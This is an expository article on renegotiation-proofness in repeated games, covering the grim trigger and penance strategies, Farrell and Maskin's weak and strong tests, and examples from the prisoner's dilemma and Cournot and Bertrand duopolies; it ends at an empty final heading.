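# Renegotiation-proofness and the erosion of punishment threats after a deviation

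## Threats in repeated games and the temptation to forgive

Two parties can often keep an agreement without a court to enforce it because each fears how the other will respond to a breach. Rival firms keep prices high for fear of a price war, and neighbouring states respect a truce for fear of reprisals. But punishment usually hurts both sides, so after a breach both may prefer to overlook it and carry on. A party that foresees this has little to fear from breaking the agreement. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof, roughly, if it rests only on punishments that the two parties would not both want to call off after a breach.

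### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study such agreements through repeated games, in which the same players play one game over and over and see what everyone did in earlier periods. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. In each period two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, and Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gave the choices these payoffs, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

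| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting always gives a player one more than cooperating, 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. If they play only once, both therefore defect and get 0. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing his own strategy alone. It is also Pareto-dominated, meaning that another outcome, mutual cooperation, is better for every player.

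Repetition changes this only if the players know of no last period. With a known last period both would defect in it, so neither would have anything to lose by defecting in the period before, and the reasoning runs back to the start. The standard model therefore lets the game go on for ever and has players care less about later payoffs. The discount factor, δ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to a payoff one period later. A payoff two periods away gets the weight δ², and so on, so that a steady payoff of 2 from now on is worth 2/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 that comes to 20. (Farrell and Maskin multiply all such sums by 1 − δ to get averages per period, which leaves every comparison as it was.)

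A strategy in the repeated game specifies what a player will do after every possible history, including histories the strategy is meant to prevent. A deviation is an action that departs from the players' agreed strategies.

### Permanent defection as a threat

The simplest agreement that might sustain cooperation is what economists call the grim trigger. Both players cooperate until one of them defects, and from then on both defect forever.

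A player who keeps to the agreement gets 2 in every period, worth 2/(1 − δ). A player who deviates gets 3 now and 0 in every later period, worth 3. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, when δ is at least 1/3, and less patient players will deviate.

The parts of this comparison matter separately later, so let g be the deviator's gain from deviating, L the deviator's loss if punished, and K the punisher's loss from punishing, all valued at the moment of deviation. Here g = 3 − 2 = 1. The deviator forgoes 2 in each period from the next one on, so L = 2δ/(1 − δ), and the threat deters when L is at least g. At δ = 0.2 the loss is only 0.5, so the threat fails. At δ = 0.9 the loss is 18, far more than the gain, so the threat deters.

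The punisher's payoff also falls from 2 to 0 in every period after the deviation, so his loss, K, is also 18. K excludes the −1 he received in the period of the deviation, because nothing he does afterwards can recover it. The potential deviator does not count K when deciding whether to cooperate. If he believes the threat, he cooperates and neither player incurs these losses, but it remains to be shown whether he should believe it.

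### Threats that the punisher would drop alone

Well before anyone worried about renegotiation, game theorists recognized that some threats are empty because the person who made them would not want to carry them out.

The standard example is a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of twenty markets in turn. When a competitor enters, the store can fight a price war that hurts both, or collude and share the market. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that it is a Nash equilibrium for the store always to fight and for competitors never to enter. Nobody enters, so the store never has to carry out its threat. But if a competitor did enter the last market, the store would collude, because fighting would only lose it money with no later entry to deter. The store therefore has no reputation to protect in the nineteenth market and would collude there too, and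 the same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first.

Subgame perfection rules out threats that a player would gain by not carrying out. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player can gain by deviating unilaterally after any history, including those that call for punishment. After each history, the strategies must therefore form an equilibrium for the rest of the game, called the continuation equilibrium at that history.

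The prisoner's dilemma also has empty threats of this kind. Under tit-for-tat, each player begins by cooperating and then copies the other's previous move. Suppose both follow it, δ is 0.9, and player 1 defects once. Player 2 is then supposed to defect while player 1 cooperates, and the two swap roles every period after that. Player 2's payoffs are 3, −1, 3, −1, and so on, for a discounted total of about 11. If he ignores the defection and cooperates instead, tit-for-tat returns both players to cooperation, and his discounted total is 20. He can do this without player 1's agreement, so tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect at this discount factor, although its threat would deter anyone who believed it.

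The grim trigger passes the test. Once the punishment has begun, each player expects the other to defect in every period whatever happens. A player who cooperates by himself gets −1 instead of 0 and changes nothing about the future. Modica (2025), in *notes for repeated games*, states more generally that repeating an equilibrium of the one-shot game after every history is always subgame-perfect, because nothing a player does today affects how the others will play tomorrow, so today's best choice is the best choice in the one-shot game. So if δ is at least 1/3, neither player has a reason to depart from the grim trigger on his own, before or after a deviation.

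The punisher stands to lose 18 but has no wish to back out, because he cannot recover any of it on his own. K compares the punishment with a return to cooperation, which requires both players.

### Why both would call it off

Two players who can talk to each other can change their plans jointly as well as individually. After a deviation at δ = 0.9, they face permanent defection, worth 0 to each, and either could point out that going back to cooperation is worth 20 to each. Farrell and Maskin imagine the injured player proposing that they overlook the offence. If the other accepts, both gain. This is renegotiation, which means jointly deciding, after play has begun, to replace the prescribed continuation with another.

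Before deviating, a player who expects to be forgiven compares 20 from cooperating throughout with 3 today and cooperation from tomorrow, which is worth 3 + 18 = 21. Deviating is better because the gain g is still 1, while the loss L has fallen from the threatened 18 to 0. A player who can count on forgiveness once can also count on it again. If the other player forgave every time, the best plan would be to defect in every period and collect 30, while the other player, at −1 a period, ended up with −10. The other player would not accept this, since defecting in return yields at least 0. A general expectation of forgiveness therefore removes the incentive that sustained cooperation.

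Threats of this kind are common outside the prisoner's dilemma. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study an expert who repeatedly advises a decision-maker with somewhat different interests. The proverb "Fool me once, shame on you. Fool me twice, shame on me" suggests a grim trigger strategy, in which the decision-maker believes the expert until she discovers a lie, then ignores everything he says. Ignoring him is an equilibrium, because an expert who is ignored has no reason to tell the truth. But it wastes information that both could use, and Kivinen and Kuzmics remark that any parent who has tried the proverb on a child knows they don't want to carry out the threat.

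Refusing to forgive may deter the next offence, but it is hard to reconcile with a belief that cooperation can work. Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, points out that the game still to be played has the same structure whatever has happened so far. If both players thought at the outset that cooperation was workable, they face the same prospect after a deviation. Farrell and Maskin find it inconsistent to hold that cooperation is sustainable because permanent defection is a credible threat. Players who think cooperation sustainable will not give it up for good just because somebody once cheated. If they instead regard cooperation as finished, the punishment is believable, but only because they no longer believe in the cooperation it was supposed to protect.

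Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that the past should have no bearing on what players do next, in which case no threat can work and repeating a game achieves nothing. Farrell and Maskin acknowledge that position and call it extreme. Cooperation requires history to matter, and the difficulty is to say how much it can matter when players are free to talk. In outline, their answer is that the past can determine which of several continuations the players follow when none is better for both than another, but it cannot hold them to a continuation when the same agreement contains another that both prefer.

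### What talking again costs

In an infinite game the argument can feel like a trick with mirrors, because the cooperation that the players would return to itself depends on a threat. Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example with only two periods in which that complication disappears. Two players play this game twice:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
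| A | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| B | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When played once, the game has a good equilibrium, in which both players choose B and get 3, and a bad one, in which both choose C and get 1. The best outcome is for both to choose A and get 4, but this is not an equilibrium because either player could switch to B and get 5. If the game is played twice, the players can agree to choose A in the first period and B in the second, or C in the second if anyone deviates in the first. Deviating gains a player 1 in the first period and loses 2 in the second, so the threat deters deviation when the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, each player expects 4 + 0.9 × 3 = 6.7 from following the plan. The plan is subgame-perfect because it prescribes an equilibrium of the remaining game at each step.

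Suppose one player has deviated in the first period, and the players can talk again before the second. They can both have 3 or both have 1, and both options are stable without any further threat, so it is hard to see why they would settle on 1. But if they will choose B in the second period whatever happened in the first, nothing deters a deviation in the first period. The best they can then do is choose B twice, which is worth 5.7 to each player, one point less than if they could not talk again.

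How convincing this is depends on why one thinks the players would pick the better equilibrium. Ray acknowledges that individual rationality alone gives them no reason to, since a player who expects the other to choose C should choose C too. The move to B requires an assumption of collective rationality, that people who can confer will not keep an arrangement that is worse for both of them.

Farrell and Maskin defend the assumption that players can renegotiate by arguing that economists had been relying on it all along. Repeated games have a great many subgame-perfect equilibria, including permanent defection from the first period. Anyone who uses the theory to explain cooperation already assumes that the players settle on one of the good ones, presumably by talking beforehand. If they can do that before play begins, they can do it after a deviation. This seems right as far as it goes, and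 anyone who allows the first conversation but forbids later ones has to justify the difference. Ray describes a case where the players discuss how to proceed and then turn off all conversation, so that each punishes expecting the other to do the same. Some parties are in that position, but most firms, governments and families can keep talking. Even so, being able to talk does not guarantee that they will reach agreement after one has cheated the other. Farrell and Maskin assume that negotiators are competent, have complete information about the game, and easily find any deal that both prefer.

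### Where the idea came from

The concept circulated for several years before it reached a journal. In their short reply *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) date it to notes of 1983–84 by "one of us". A review of Eric van Damme's article *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) indicates that this was Joseph Farrell, crediting the proposal to his 1983 manuscript "Credible repeated game equilibrium".

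Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray arrived at the same basic definition independently. In *Collective Dynamic Consistency in Repeated Games* (1989), they require that an equilibrium never prescribe, after any history, a course that the players would jointly wish to replace with another that could itself withstand deviation and renegotiation. They warn that this requirement is clear enough for games of fixed length but raises serious conceptual difficulties in infinite ones. Their article and Farrell and Maskin's main paper appeared one after the other in the first volume of *Games and Economic Behavior*. Pearce had already proposed a rival definition, which differs on which alternatives the players can credibly turn to.

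Farrell's manuscript also contained the conjecture that renegotiation would destroy all cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and leave only mutual defection. This is a natural guess if one has the grim trigger in mind, but the argument against the grim trigger depends on the punishment hurting the punisher, and not every punishment does. By October 1986, van Damme (1986) had shown in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation with a punishment that benefits the injured player, who therefore has no wish to call it off.

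## Weakly and strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium

### The weak test

Farrell and Maskin turned the idea behind van Damme's punishment into a general test. They call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) if none of its continuation equilibria Pareto-dominates another, meaning that both players never prefer what the strategies prescribe after one history to what they prescribe after another. The grim trigger fails this test because both players prefer the cooperation it prescribes before a deviation to the permanent defection it prescribes afterward.

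The test for weak renegotiation-proofness compares an equilibrium's continuations only with one another. By agreeing on their strategies, the players have accepted that they would really play any continuation those strategies prescribe, so they don't need to invent an alternative to a bad one. Bernheim and Ray call the same condition internal consistency.

Because domination requires both players to be better off, a punishment can be renegotiation-proof even if the punisher gains nothing from it, as long as it leaves him no worse off than forgiving would. He is then indifferent between the two and has no reason to agree to forgive.

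A WRP equilibrium always exists. If the players repeat any Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game in every period, whatever has happened, their strategies are subgame-perfect. Because play is the same after every history, there are no two different continuations to compare.

So permanent defection from the first period onwards is WRP, even though it fails the test as the punishment in the grim trigger, because players who never planned to cooperate have no cooperative plan to go back to. Evans and Maskin (1989) point out in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that the test is lenient in this respect. Repeating a poor one-shot equilibrium passes even if the game has a better one that the players could repeat instead. If the players of Ray's two-period game played it for ever, choosing C every time would be WRP, although it would give them 1 a period and choosing B every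 time would give them 3.

### One period of penance

In the prisoner's dilemma, a punishment of the kind van Damme used can last a single period. Both players cooperate until one deviates. In the next period the deviator cooperates while the other player defects, so the deviator gets −1 and the other gets 3. Both then return to cooperating. Such a punishment is a penance, in which the deviator accepts a loss that benefits the injured party.

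The strategies must also specify what happens if a player deviates during the penance. If the deviator defects when he should be cooperating, his penance starts again in the next period. If the punisher fails to defect, he has to do penance and the original deviator's penance ends. If both players deviate in the same period, any fixed rule will work, and Farrell and Maskin punish player 2.

One of three things to check is whether the threat deters deviation. The deviator's gain, g, is still 1. In the following period he gets −1 instead of 2, so his loss, L, is 3δ. The threat deters him if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

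It is less obvious that the deviator will go through with the penance, since he could defect again and get 0 instead of −1. But he would then face the same penance in the next period, so he gains by refusing only if the penance and the cooperation that follows are together worth less than 0 to him. They are worth −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 0 when δ is at least 1/3. This is also the condition for not deviating in the first place.

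Finally, the punisher gets 3 in the penance period instead of the 2 he would get by forgiving. His loss from punishing, K, is −δ when valued at the moment of deviation, so he gains by punishing. He also has no reason to depart from the penance on his own, because defecting is his best choice in that period and cooperating would only lead to a penance for him.

At δ = 0.9, the three possible continuations have these values:

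| Continuation | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 20 | 20 |
| Player 1 does penance | 17 | 21 |
| Player 2 does penance | 21 | 17 |

None of the continuation equilibria is better for both players than another, so the equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP). If player 1 deviates and then proposes skipping the punishment, player 2 will refuse, because punishing yields 21 and returning to cooperation yields only 20. Player 1 therefore expects 3 + 0.9 × 17 = 18.3 from deviating, which is less than the 20 from cooperating throughout, and so cooperates.

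The penance begins like the response to a defection under tit-for-tat, but the players do not keep swapping roles. Both treat the punisher's defection as part of the agreement, so the punished player does not retaliate.

The grim trigger also required δ to be at least 1/3, although at δ = 0.9 the deviator would lose 18 under it and only 2.7 under the penance. The thresholds coincide because at δ = 1/3 the penance is worth 0 to the deviator, the same as permanent defection. No punishment can leave him with less, since he can always get at least 0 by defecting in every period. Below 1/3, therefore, no punishment deters him, and from 1/3 upwards a single period of penance is enough. In their reply to van Damme, Farrell and Maskin confirm that renegotiation does not shrink the range of discount factors that sustain cooperation in this game.

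They regard this as unusual. In the prisoner's dilemma, the injured player can hold the deviator down to 0, the payoff the deviator can guarantee himself, and still earn 3. That is more than he could get from any agreement that also gave the other player a positive payoff. In most games, a punisher has to choose between hurting the deviator and maximizing his own payoff.

### A general condition for punishments that survive

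Farrell and Maskin's main theorem describes what patient players can achieve under the weak test in any two-player game. It uses average payoffs per period, so permanent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 2 to each player instead of 20.

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can force on him when he responds as well as he can. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players who don't renegotiate can sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any pair of average payoffs, v₁ for player 1 and v₂ for player 2, that the game can produce and that gives each player more than his minimax payoff. The question is how many of these pairs they can still sustain when punishments must also be renegotiation-proof.

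For any pair of actions a, let uⱼ(a) be player j's payoff, and let cᵢ(a) be the most that player i could get by choosing a different action while the other player sticks to a. By Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1, v is the payoff of a WRP equilibrium for all δ close enough to 1 if for each player i there is an action pair aⁱ such that

cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and uⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ, where j is the other player.

The players use the action pair aⁱ to punish player i. The first inequality means that player i gets less than he did under the agreement, even if he breaks his punishment in the way that is best for him. The second means that the other player gets at least as much while punishing as he did under the agreement, so he has no reason to call off the punishment.

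In the prisoner's dilemma, the action pair in which player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects gives player 2 a payoff of 3 and leaves player 1 with at most 0. These payoffs satisfy both inequalities for every v that the folk theorem allows, so patient players can still sustain every payoff they could sustain without renegotiation.

The proof builds the punishment as follows. Suppose player 1 deviates. The players then use a¹ for some number of periods, t, and afterwards return to the agreement. At the start of the punishment, player 1's average payoff from then on is

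p₁ = (1 − δᵗ)u₁(a¹) + δᵗv₁.

The punishment must be long enough to deter player 1 from deviating. If m₁ is the highest payoff he could get in a single period, the punishment deters him when (1 − δ)m₁ + δp₁ is less than v₁. But if the punishment is too long, he will not submit to it. Breaking it gives him at most c₁(a¹) for one period and then restarts the punishment, so he will submit as long as p₁ is greater than c₁(a¹). His prospects improve as the return to the agreement gets closer, so he does not become more inclined to break the punishment later.

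When the players are patient enough, some punishment length always does both. Farrell and Maskin choose t so that the total payoff from one period at m₁ and t periods of punishment is less than that from t + 1 periods of keeping to the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, t = 1 is enough, because a deviator gets 3 and then −1, a total of 2, while two periods of cooperation would give him 4.

Throughout player 1's punishment, player 2 expects at least v₂, so he never prefers the agreement to the punishment. Since player 1 never prefers the punishment, neither option is better for both players.

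Conversely, any payoffs that are WRP at some discount factor must satisfy the theorem's two conditions, except that cᵢ(aⁱ) may equal vᵢ. To see why, consider the continuation of a WRP equilibrium that is worst for player 1. It gives him no more than v₁, and it must give player 2 at least v₂, because otherwise both would prefer the original agreement. Player 1 must also be willing to take the action that this continuation prescribes in its first period. Cheating cannot lead to a continuation worse for him than this one, so the one-period payoff from cheating cannot exceed what this continuation gives him.

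The remaining case is that player 2 does badly in the first period and makes up for it later. The rest of the punishment would then be better for player 2 than the whole. If it were also better for player 1, the equilibrium would not be WRP. If it were not, it would be a continuation just as bad for player 1 and better for player 2, and the argument could have started from there instead. The punisher must therefore get at least v₂ from the first period of the punishment, because if a later reward were needed to make up for an early loss, both players would skip ahead to the reward.

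The discussion so far concerns games with two players. Farrell and Maskin note that the results extend easily to three or more, but they doubt that the concept is as easy to extend, because a subgroup of players might then renegotiate among themselves.

### A gap in the proof

The players also need a way to get the payoffs v. If a single action pair yields them, they can repeat it in every period. Otherwise they have to alternate between action pairs whose payoffs average to v. Their continuation payoffs then change from period to period, and the equilibrium fails the test if both players would prefer to be at a different point in the sequence.

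Farrell and Maskin dealt with this by keeping all the players' prospects on a downward-sloping straight line, so that any move along it helps one player and hurts the other. The line starts at the payoffs from the punishment a¹ and runs through v. For their payoffs to average v, the players need another action pair with payoffs on the line beyond v. Farrell and Maskin argued that the players could always produce such a pair by randomizing independently.

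Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, showed with a counterexample that this step is wrong. Günther (2017) had already set out the problem in a working paper with the same title, using this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Down | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the players could both see the same coin toss, they could play Up and Right on heads and Down and Left on tails, averaging 3 and 1. If each tosses his own coin, they land half the time in one of the two cells that pay both players nothing, and average only 1.5 and 0.5. Independent randomizing therefore cannot reach some of the payoffs between (2, 2) and (4, 0). Günther takes (2.5, 1) as the target and finds punishments that satisfy both conditions of the theorem. But if a line is drawn from either punishment through the target, the part beyond the target contains no payoff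 that the players can produce by randomizing independently.

To fix this, he looks for two action pairs, one on each side of the target, that lie on a downward-sloping line through it. He shows that such pairs exist whenever the theorem's conditions hold. The players alternate between these pairs in normal times. The punishment may also have to change, because the old one could lie below the new line, where both players might prefer to return to the agreement. In his version of the punishment, the players use a¹ for one period and then follow a sequence that starts slightly worse than usual for player 1 and no worse for player 2.

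Günther claimed in 2017 that this saved the theorem exactly as Farrell and Maskin had stated it. In the journal version, Günther and colleagues instead give a correct proof "with slightly more demanding sufficient conditions". It seems safest to treat the original conditions as very nearly sufficient. The gap does not affect mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma or equal sharing in the two duopolies below, because in each case the players get their payoffs by repeating a single action pair.

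### When the punisher's profit tempts the deviator

The two conditions are easy to satisfy when the punisher can profit in a way the deviator cannot exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the punisher gets 3, and the deviator can get at most 0 by breaking his penance. Farrell and Maskin's other examples are harder because the deviator would also like to sell in a market that is profitable for the punisher.

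In the Cournot model, two firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Farrell and Maskin assume that production is free and that the price is 2 minus the total quantity. A monopolist would produce 1 and earn 1, so two colluding firms can earn a total profit of 1 at most. By the folk theorem, patient firms could sustain any division of this profit if they could not renegotiate.

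Suppose two firms share the monopoly profit of 1 equally and firm 1 then overproduces. As a penance, firm 1 can shut down for a while and let firm 2 produce the monopoly quantity. Firm 2 then earns 1 instead of 0.5, so it is happy to punish. If firm 1 breaks the penance, its most profitable output is 0.5, which lowers the price to 0.5 and earns it 0.25. This is less than the 0.5 it earns under collusion, so a patient firm will accept the penance and wait for collusion to resume.

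A firm with a small share is harder to punish. If firm 1 gets only 0.2 from the agreement, it could earn more, 0.25, by cheating during this punishment. Firm 2 can respond by producing more than the monopoly quantity, which lowers the price and reduces what firm 1 can earn by cheating. If firm 2 produces 1.2, firm 1 can get at most 0.16 by cheating. Firm 2 earns 0.96 if firm 1 complies, still more than the 0.8 it gets from the agreement.

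Flooding the market also reduces firm 2's own profit, which limits how severely it can punish firm 1. If firm 2 produces q, firm 1 can get (2 − q)²/4 by cheating, and firm 2 earns q(2 − q) if firm 1 stays out. At q = 4/3, these profits are 1/9 and 8/9. Each firm therefore needs more than 1/9 of the collusive profit, because a firm with 1/9 or less has so little to lose that the other firm cannot punish it effectively without earning less than it does under the agreement.

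In the Bertrand model, with the same costs and demand as before, the firms set prices and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. If firm 2 punishes by charging a particular price and serving the whole market, firm 1 can charge slightly less and take practically all of firm 2's profit. But firm 1's payoff from cheating must be less than its share of the collusive profit, while firm 2's profit from punishing must be at least as large as its own share. So firm 1's share must be larger than firm 2's. The same argument with the roles reversed requires firm 2's share to be larger, which is impossible. If firms cannot randomize their prices, the only WRP outcome is that both sell at cost and earn nothing.

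In Farrell and Maskin's solution, the punisher, firm 2, draws its price at random, so firm 1 does not know what price it has to beat. If firm 1 charges a high price, it will probably lose the customers, and if it charges a low one, it will earn little from them. Firm 2 can choose the probabilities so that firm 1 expects the same profit, π, from every price in the relevant range. Firm 2 charges the monopoly price with probability π and a lower price otherwise. Its own expected profit is π(1 − ln π) when firm 1 does not undercut it. At π = 0.4, a cheating firm can expect 0.4 and the punisher about 0.77.

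Firm 1 can have a share v₁ of the collusive profit only if firm 2 can earn its own share, 1 − v₁, while keeping π below v₁. This requires v₁(2 − ln v₁) > 1, so v₁ must be greater than about 0.318. Each firm therefore needs almost a third of the profit, compared with a ninth in the Cournot model. The calculation also assumes, as Farrell and Maskin do throughout, that each player can afterwards observe how the other randomized, though they remark that this assumption isn't strictly necessary.

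The result for definite prices depends on firms being able to undercut by an arbitrarily small amount. Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies*, find that if prices come in discrete steps, weak renegotiation-proofness no longer rules out any relevant subgame-perfect outcome. Theorem 1 suggests why, at least for equal shares. Firm 2 can punish at the lowest price on the grid that earns it half the monopoly profit. Firm 1 must undercut this price by a whole step, so it earns slightly less than half, which satisfies the strict inequality. But firm 1 will submit to this punishment only if it still expects nearly its full share of the collusive profit, so the threat deters only extremely patient firms. Price competition therefore seems to make renegotiation-proof collusion difficult, but the claim that it makes such collusion impossible does not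 deserve much weight.

### A game with no usable punishment

Farrell and Maskin also give an example in which every punishment fails. It is a version of stone-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. In the only one-shot equilibrium, each player chooses at random with equal probabilities and gets 1/3 on average. They could instead get about 1/2 each by taking turns to win. Without renegotiation, patient players could sustain this turn-taking by threatening to return to random play.

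When player 2 is punishing player 1, only one of player 2's three moves beats whatever player 1 chooses, so player 2 cannot win more often than he plays his most frequent move. But player 1 could win at least that often by always choosing the move that beats player 2's most frequent one. Player 1 could therefore get at least as high a payoff by breaking the punishment as player 2 gets by carrying it out. As in the Bertrand model with definite prices, neither player's share in the agreement can then be smaller than the other's, so the shares must be equal.

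The argument applies to every continuation, so after any history the two players must expect equal payoffs. If they expected 1/2 each after one history and 1/3 each after another, the first would be better for both. All continuations must therefore be worth the same, so a player who deviates loses nothing afterwards. The players can only repeat the one-shot equilibrium, no matter how patient they are.

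The result in this example depends on its exact payoffs. Evans and Maskin point out that a slight change to them lets patient players again reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that no other outcome Pareto-dominates. They prove that a generic two-player game with finitely many actions has a WRP equilibrium with Pareto-efficient payoffs for every δ close enough to 1. "Generic" here means that an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can turn any exceptional game into one the theorem covers, and that a game it covers stays covered under any sufficiently small change.

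Evans and Maskin move a target along the efficient frontier, from player 2's favorite outcome to player 1's. They show that at some point on this path there are punishments for both players that satisfy the conditions of Theorem 1, if the first condition is allowed to hold with equality. They then show that, except in special cases, either the inequality is strict or the target is a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game and needs no punishment. Because they use the sufficient conditions from the 1989 version of Theorem 1, one would want to check their argument against the corrected conditions before relying on it in full generality.

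The result guarantees only that at least one efficient outcome survives. In the duopolies, the more lopsided divisions of profit do not. The guarantee also covers only the payoffs the players get if nobody deviates. The punishments that support those payoffs may still be wasteful, as they are when a Cournot firm floods the market or a Bertrand firm draws its price at random.

### The strong test

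Wasteful punishments are a problem because players who renegotiate can choose plans outside their original agreement. If a different agreement is better for both, and they could trust each other to keep it, they might as well switch to it. Farrell and Maskin therefore call a WRP equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) if no other WRP equilibrium Pareto-dominates any of its continuation equilibria.

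Permanent defection is weakly renegotiation-proof. If the players are patient, it is not strongly renegotiation-proof, because cooperation with penance is also weakly renegotiation-proof and is better for both players. Cooperation with penance is strongly renegotiation-proof because the players' payoffs are efficient even during the penance, so any change that helped the deviator would hurt the punisher.

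In the two-player case, Ariel Rubinstein's older concept of a strongly perfect equilibrium requires every continuation to be Pareto-efficient. Strong renegotiation-proofness does not include this requirement, which Farrell and Maskin consider too strict. They think an agreement should not be rejected because both players would prefer another plan, if the players could not trust each other to carry that plan out.

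An example with two advertisers illustrates the difference between weakly and strongly renegotiation-proof equilibria. Each firm can run a high campaign, a low campaign, or a "dirty" one that turns the rival's prominence against it. If one firm runs a high campaign and the other a low one, the first earns 3 and the second 0, so by taking turns they can divide 3 between them. If one runs a high campaign and the other a dirty one, the first loses 2 and the second gains 2. To punish firm 1, the firms can have it run high campaigns while firm 2 runs dirty ones, then move to a division in which firm 1 gets 1 and firm 2 gets 2.

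The dirty campaigns are wasteful because the firms earn a total of 0 in those periods when they could earn 3. But firm 2 gets 2 in every period during and after the punishment, and no WRP equilibrium gives either firm more than 2. Firm 2 would therefore prefer no other credible agreement, so the punishment survives.

Strong renegotiation-proofness rules out some outcomes in the Cournot model. A firm with a 0.2 share of the profit can be deterred from deviating only if the other firm overproduces, and during that punishment both firms would prefer another weakly renegotiation-proof agreement. When firms are patient, only divisions that give each firm more than a quarter of the profit remain, because a firm can enforce these by producing the monopoly quantity.

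In the Bertrand model, no equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof. Suppose the firms share the profit equally and punish with the random price that leaves a cheat with 0.4 and earns the punisher 0.77. If firm 1 cheats and the punishment lasts a few periods before equal sharing resumes, firm 1 might expect an average of about 0.45 when the punishment starts, and firm 2 about 0.53. The total is 0.98, less than the monopoly profit of 1, because the punisher often charges less than the monopoly price. But sufficiently patient firms could also sustain a division of 0.46 and 0.54, which is better for both, so they would abandon the punishment for the new agreement.

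A different punishment does not help. It would rule out a better agreement of this kind only if firm 2 earned at least 0.682 while punishing, which is the most any efficient WRP agreement can give it. But firm 2 can earn that much only at prices that would let firm 1 earn 0.318 by undercutting, and 0.318 is already the least firm 1 gets in any such agreement. Farrell and Maskin prove that no equilibrium of this game is SRP for all discount factors close to 1. They state, without giving the longer proof, that there is also no SRP equilibrium at any single discount factor close enough to 1.

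The following table shows which efficient outcomes patient players can sustain under the two tests:

| Game | Weakly renegotiation-proof | Strongly renegotiation-proof |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | All that give both players more than 0 | The same |
| Advertising | Each firm gets between 1 and 2 of a total of 3 | The same |
| Cournot duopoly | Each firm gets more than 1/9 of the profit | Each firm gets more than 1/4 |
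| Bertrand duopoly | Each firm gets more than about 0.318 of the profit | No equilibrium exists |
| Stone-paper-scissors variant | None | None |

A game with no SRP equilibrium is hard to interpret. The firms in the Bertrand model will do something, but the concept does not predict what. SRP also seems to rule out agreements for a doubtful reason. In the example above, the firms abandon their punishment for a division of 0.46 and 0.54. But enforcing that division also requires a random price, so its own punishments have the same weakness, and the firms would abandon those for yet another agreement. If they can foresee this, they have no good reason to trust the new agreement more than the old one.

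Farrell and Maskin acknowledge this difficulty with the strong test. They introduced it because not every WRP equilibrium is credible, but it lets any WRP equilibrium, credible or not, disqualify another. They conclude that the weak test admits too many equilibria and that the strong one is perhaps too demanding. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a later paper that adds a proposal stage at the end of each period, calls the strong notion arguably the more satisfactory of the two because it allows comparisons with plans outside the original agreement. This is a good reason to make such comparisons, but it leaves open which outside plans should count. Farrell and Maskin suggest an intermediate concept that compares an equilibrium only with a suitable subset of WRP equilibria and has a solution at every discount factor. Bernheim and Ray's "consistent" sets are another attempt to solve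 the same problem.

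## Other answers to when a punishment survives renegotiation

Weak renegotiation-proofness assumes that players who can talk will switch to another continuation if both prefer it and their agreement already prescribes it after some other history. Economists still use this definition, as Kivinen and Kuzmics do in their study of expert advice, but the premise combines several assumptions that one can doubt separately. It assumes that cooperation is as believable after a breach as it was before, and that neither player can appeal to the old agreement once both have agreed to a change. It also assumes that suggesting a change carries no risk, so that if the other player refuses, the two continue the punishment.

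*Reneging and Renegotiation* drops the assumption about belief, so a player who cheats early in the game finds that others distrust his later promises. In some games this allows much more cooperation than Farrell and Maskin's approach, presumably because a cheat can no longer talk others out of punishing him. In other games it rules out efficient equilibria even for very patient players. Distrust after a breach is easier to justify when players are unsure of each other's motives than when everyone already knows the cheat's incentives. Farrell and Maskin exclude such uncertainty by assuming complete information.

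*Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018) shows that the weak test also depends more than Farrell and Maskin thought on each player seeing how the other randomized. If players see only the resulting action, later play has to compensate a randomizing player for the less profitable actions, or he would not be willing to randomize. Some of the compensating continuations may then be better for both players than others, which the weak test forbids. In the paper's example, the only WRP equilibrium left repeats an inefficient one-shot equilibrium.

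Ray thinks the premise, on its own terms, should be taken further. Suppose players expect to play one of two equilibria from tomorrow on, one paying them 1 and 2 and the other 2 and 1. Neither is better for both players, so the pair passes the weak test. But players who accept both equilibria can also alternate between them, and can threaten each player with the one he likes less. Ray argues that such threats could sustain an outcome today that pays each player 8, which would give them a far better plan using only continuations they already believed in.

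### Comparing an agreement with its rivals

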